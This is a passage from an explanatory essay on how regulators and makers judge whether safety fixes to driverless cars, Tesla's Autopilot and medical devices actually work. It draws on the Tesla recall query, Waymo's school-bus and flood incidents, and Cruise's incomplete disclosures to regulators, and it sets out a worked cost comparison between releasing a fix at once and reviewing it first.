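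On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. The opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), reports 20 crashes after the remedy.

The counts of 13 crashes before the fix and 20 after it don't show that the record got worse, because they aren't comparable. The 13 include only fatal crashes, over a period of years. The 20 include crashes of any severity over about four months, and the document records no deaths or injuries among them. Neither count comes with the number of miles driven on Autopilot, so nobody can convert them into rates.

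NHTSA's own tests were more informative. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers obscured the camera, they found no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. A test like that can expose a weak fix without waiting for a crash. NHTSA also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily switch it off.

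NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, now have the update. This figure doesn't measure whether the update works. The query appears to be still open more than two and a half years after it began.

### Who does the observing

Neither Waymo nor the district's own bus drivers told the Austin school district that Waymo cars were passing its buses. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found the passes by reviewing video from cameras meant to catch human drivers, after an incident in Atlanta made the news.

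The Verge suggests that this may be why most of the known cases are in Austin. In a city where people notice only one pass in ten, the old rate would lead to about 0.9 reports in six school weeks. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 41% chance of no reports, so a lack of complaints would be very weak evidence that the fix worked there.

The maker can observe far more than an outsider because it logs every encounter. But it also decides what counts as a failure and which failures belong to the defect it has just fixed. An outside count can check the maker's. If Waymo's monitoring had independently flagged 18 of the 24 passes the district counted, a reasonable guess would be that it also misses about a quarter of passes in cities without cameras. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that comparison.

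Federal crash-reporting rules don't cover failures that cause no crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars, and of cars using driver assistance like Autopilot, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Most of the 20 crashes in the Tesla query came from these reports. But none of the 24 school bus passes in Austin involved a crash, so the order would not have required companies to report them.

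NHTSA can ask a company for data on such incidents during an investigation. It has done so with Waymo, but its filing for the school-bus recall query marks the total count as confidential, Bot Mutiny reports. So outsiders can't repeat the Poisson comparison with the most complete data.

The official response has also been slow. Two weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, the district's cameras showed that it was incomplete. NHTSA's filing for the recall query is dated 6 November 2026, almost a year later. When the NTSB opened its own investigation in January, Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

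### Testing on the public

Monitoring a fix on the road makes the public part of the test. The children in Austin didn't agree to that, and their school district had objected. The Verge quotes Koopman as saying that Waymo was gambling with children's lives and that "it is not their gamble to make."

The usual reply is that every release is a test on the public to some degree. Before its cars drive on real roads, no maker can rule out a failure that happens once in 100 million miles. Keeping the old software also exposes people to risk. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that companies find it hard to anticipate everything that happens in the real world.

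That reply works for risks that a maker could not have found more easily, but it doesn't excuse waiting for public driving to reveal a failure that a closed test could have shown. Waymo could have asked the district for buses in October, but it didn't test its cars around the district's parked buses until early December, after the hotfix was on every car.

The reply also depends on the maker getting a warning before anyone is badly hurt. In Austin the maker got many warnings, because a car could pass a bus illegally without hitting a child. A fault like Cruise's may give no warning before the next injury, so the maker needs most of the evidence before releasing the fix.

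## What delay costs and who should judge the fix

Gathering evidence before releasing a fix takes time, and the faulty system usually stays in use meanwhile. People who agree on all the engineering can still disagree about how long the maker should wait and whether anyone should trust the maker's own account of the result.

### The argument for speed

The argument began over whether to allow driverless cars on the road at all. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that in 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, said 35,200 people had died on US roads the year before and asked how many more lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect cars.

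In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the effects of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths under any conditions they tried, and in some cases it caused more than half a million additional deaths. One reason is that cars that reach the road sooner can also improve sooner, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

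This reasoning applies only partly to fixes. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were already 10% safer, whereas after an incident people disagree about how safe the fixed system is. A serious failure can also end a programme. Cruise lost its California permits three weeks after its October 2023 crash and has since shut down, so its cars will never save the lives they might have saved.

Still, delaying a good fix leaves the old fault in use. Suppose Waymo had needed outside approval for its school-bus hotfix, and the review had taken 90 days, the FDA's target for a 510(k). At the old rate of 1.5 illegal passes a week, Austin would have had about 19 more passes in 90 days of term. If the hotfix only halved the rate, the delay would have caused about ten of those, because the rest would have happened even with the hotfix.

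A demanding approval process may also discourage makers from fixing things. A maker that has to submit even beneficial changes for approval may leave a minor fault alone, or save up several repairs for one submission. It may also look less hard for faults if reporting one starts a long review. It is hard to know how often this happens, because makers rarely leave a public record of the fixes they decided against.

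The FDA already accepts the argument for changes made solely for cybersecurity, which usually don't need a new 510(k). In 2016 the agency also offered to waive a reporting requirement for serious security flaws. A maker qualified if it knew of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw, told customers within 30 days, fixed it within 60, and belonged to a group that shares information about such flaws.

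Treating safety fixes the same way would be hard to justify. The maker can test whether a security patch leaves the device's treatment unchanged, as it is meant to. But a safety fix is meant to change what the device does, and retraining a network can also change behavior that nobody meant to change.

### Comparing the harms

A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile:

harm if released now = *p* × *b* × *d*

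harm if reviewed first = *h* × *w* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *b* × *d*

Here *h* is the number of injuries per week that a good fix would prevent, *w* is the length of the review in weeks, and *p* is the chance that the fix is bad. A bad fix causes *b* injuries a week for the *d* weeks before the maker withdraws it, and the review catches a share *c* of bad fixes. In both cases, a maker with a bad fix also needs time to write a better one.

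Suppose the old fault in a shuttle fleet injures someone every ten weeks and a review takes eight weeks. The fix has a 10% chance of being bad. A bad fix would injure someone every two weeks and stay in use for six weeks, and the review would catch 80% of bad fixes. The first row gives the expected injuries, and each of the others changes one input:

| Change to the example | Release now | Review first | Better choice |
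|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.86 | Release |
| The old fault injures someone every 100 weeks | 0.30 | 0.14 | Review |
| The review takes one week | 0.30 | 0.16 | Review |
| The fix has a 40% chance of being bad | 1.20 | 1.04 | Review |
| A bad fix stays in use for a year | 2.60 | 1.32 | Review |
| The fleet is parked during the review | 0.30 | 0.06 | Review |

The 40% is high but not absurd, since 39% of the operating-system fixes for timing bugs in the 2011 study were incorrect.

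Realistic uncertainty about a single input can reverse the answer. Cruise estimated one dangerous recurrence every 10 million to 100 million miles. During an eight-week review, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would expect 1.6 such collisions at the higher rate, but only 0.16 at the lower one. With the other numbers unchanged, moving from the higher rate to the lower one is enough to change the better choice from immediate release to review.

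The calculation also treats all injuries alike. Some people think a company is more to blame for an injury that its new software causes than for one it was slow to prevent. In the original example, they would have to give an injury from a bad fix more than three times the weight of an injury from delay before review became the better choice. Others would give more weight to injuries to pedestrians, who never agreed to take part.

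### What Cruise told the regulators

The maker supplies most of these numbers, chooses the diagnosis and the tests, and writes the account that the regulator reads.

After the October crash, Cruise met with regulators and tried to play a video of its car dragging the pedestrian. Connection problems kept some regulators from seeing it. Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud and preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to the investigation report quoted by Fortune (2024). The company sent regulators the video in the following weeks.

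This omission affected what evidence anyone could ask for. An official who knew only that another driver had thrown a pedestrian into the car's path would ask whether the car could have braked sooner, but Cruise's eventual fix concerned what the car did after the collision.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to write the investigation report. After three months, the firm found no intent to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover General Motors'.

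California's utilities commission settled with Cruise for $112,500, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Even then, NHTSA depended on Cruise for much of its evidence. Before closing its own investigation in January 2025, NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant. Cruise also classified 1,113 of them as involving a conflict with a pedestrian.

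Regulators could require a company to hand over the complete log and video of every serious incident within a day or two, before it has settled on an explanation. This would hardly delay a fix, so people who want fast fixes have little reason to object, apart from the expense and the privacy of anyone in the video.

### Who signs off

The people who decide whether a fix is ready differ a great deal between regimes:

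| System | Who usually approves a fix | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car under US federal rules | The company | NHTSA can investigate afterwards |
| Medical device in the US | The FDA, unless an exception or an authorised plan applies | Review before release |
| Airliner design in the US | The FAA, or company staff acting for it | Review before release, for major changes |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | An outside assessor or, for many systems, the maker | New assessment after a substantial modification |

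At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict driving and a Safety Board decides on recalls. The committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May 2026 incidents, faster than most regulators could have acted. Before deciding on the freeway recall, the board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. But both bodies are part of a company that loses money while its cars are parked.

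An outside assessor has less at stake, but the doubts about Quinn Emanuel also apply if the maker chooses and pays the assessor. A regulator has no financial stake in the release, but it usually has fewer engineers and knows the system less well.

California's regulators look more closely at expansions of a driverless service than at fixes to it. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger operating domain for Waymo. Waymo then asked the utilities commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Also in November, Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix after its own safety committee approved it.

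The same division could work well after an incident. A company should be able to restrict its system immediately without asking anyone, because that reduces the public's exposure. Lifting the restriction increases exposure again, so an outsider should agree to it first. California's freeway ban now works this way, since Waymo can't return to freeways until the DMV is satisfied.

### Restricting the system while evidence comes in

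The last row of the table suggests that parking the fleet avoids the dilemma. The old fault then does almost no harm during a delay, so even a slow review is worthwhile. The maker can often get much of this benefit by narrowing the operating domain instead.

Waymo tried this after a flood in San Antonio. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy while the final one was still in development. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS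 Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The restriction failed within a month. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). During the same storm, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) got stuck three times on a Waymo ride that should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours. At one point the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, according to AJC (2026). Waymo then halted all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused rides in San Antonio.

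A restriction depends on its own class claim, that the system will recognise the conditions it must avoid in time to avoid them. This is easy if the shuttle has to stop running at sunset, because a clock can enforce the rule. It is fairly easy for freeways, which are on the map, and much harder for floods. Waymo relied partly on weather alerts, which can come too late and don't warn of burst water mains. The company didn't answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst main.

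Restricting service also cuts off the experience needed for a permanent fix. Smith told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that a taxi service has to work in bad weather eventually. He thought Waymo would need to drive much more in such conditions, perhaps with people supervising. Waymo did keep testing in San Antonio with trained specialists in the cars, according to Government Technology.

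Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, five months after the incident, with new weather alerts and software meant to detect floodwater better (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). It had resumed service in Atlanta before the end of May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that the Atlanta return was premature and that companies should first have to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather. Her work gives her an interest in the matter, but she had a point, because Waymo had both imposed the restriction and decided when to lift it.

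In a San Francisco storm on 18 November, at least some cars were too cautious for the traffic around them. One stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). A passenger elsewhere said his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. It paused service again on 23 November, this time before the rain arrived (KPRC AM 950, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026). Stopping at deep water is better than driving into it, but these events are weak evidence that the original fault is gone, because the recall concerned faster roads.

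Pauses also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Passengers may have to wait or pay more, and many will travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance, a long pause could also lead to injuries. But that figure averages over all kinds of weather, so it can't show who drives better on a flooded road.

### When restriction isn't available

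Regulators can ground a whole aircraft type, as they did with the 737 MAX, but that doesn't help a crew already in the air. The crew can't stop mid-flight, so they need a safe way to fly without the faulty function.

Implanted devices are harder still, because switching off a defibrillator whose software misses one dangerous heart rhythm would leave the patient unprotected against all of them. An insulin pump is easier because its wearer can turn off automatic dosing overnight, but the wearer then has to accept the high and low blood sugar that the automation was preventing.

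The maker and the regulator have to weigh the old fault against the risk of the fix. In August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for Abbott pacemakers implanted in about 465,000 people in the United States. An attacker within radio range could have changed the pacing or drained the battery, although nobody knew of a patient harmed this way. Experience with earlier updates suggested that the update would make about 0.003% of the devices stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had it.

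The FDA and Abbott advised patients to discuss the decision with their doctors. For people whose hearts depended on the pacemaker, they suggested doing the update somewhere with temporary pacing and a replacement device available. This made a failed update much less dangerous without making anyone wait months for the fix.
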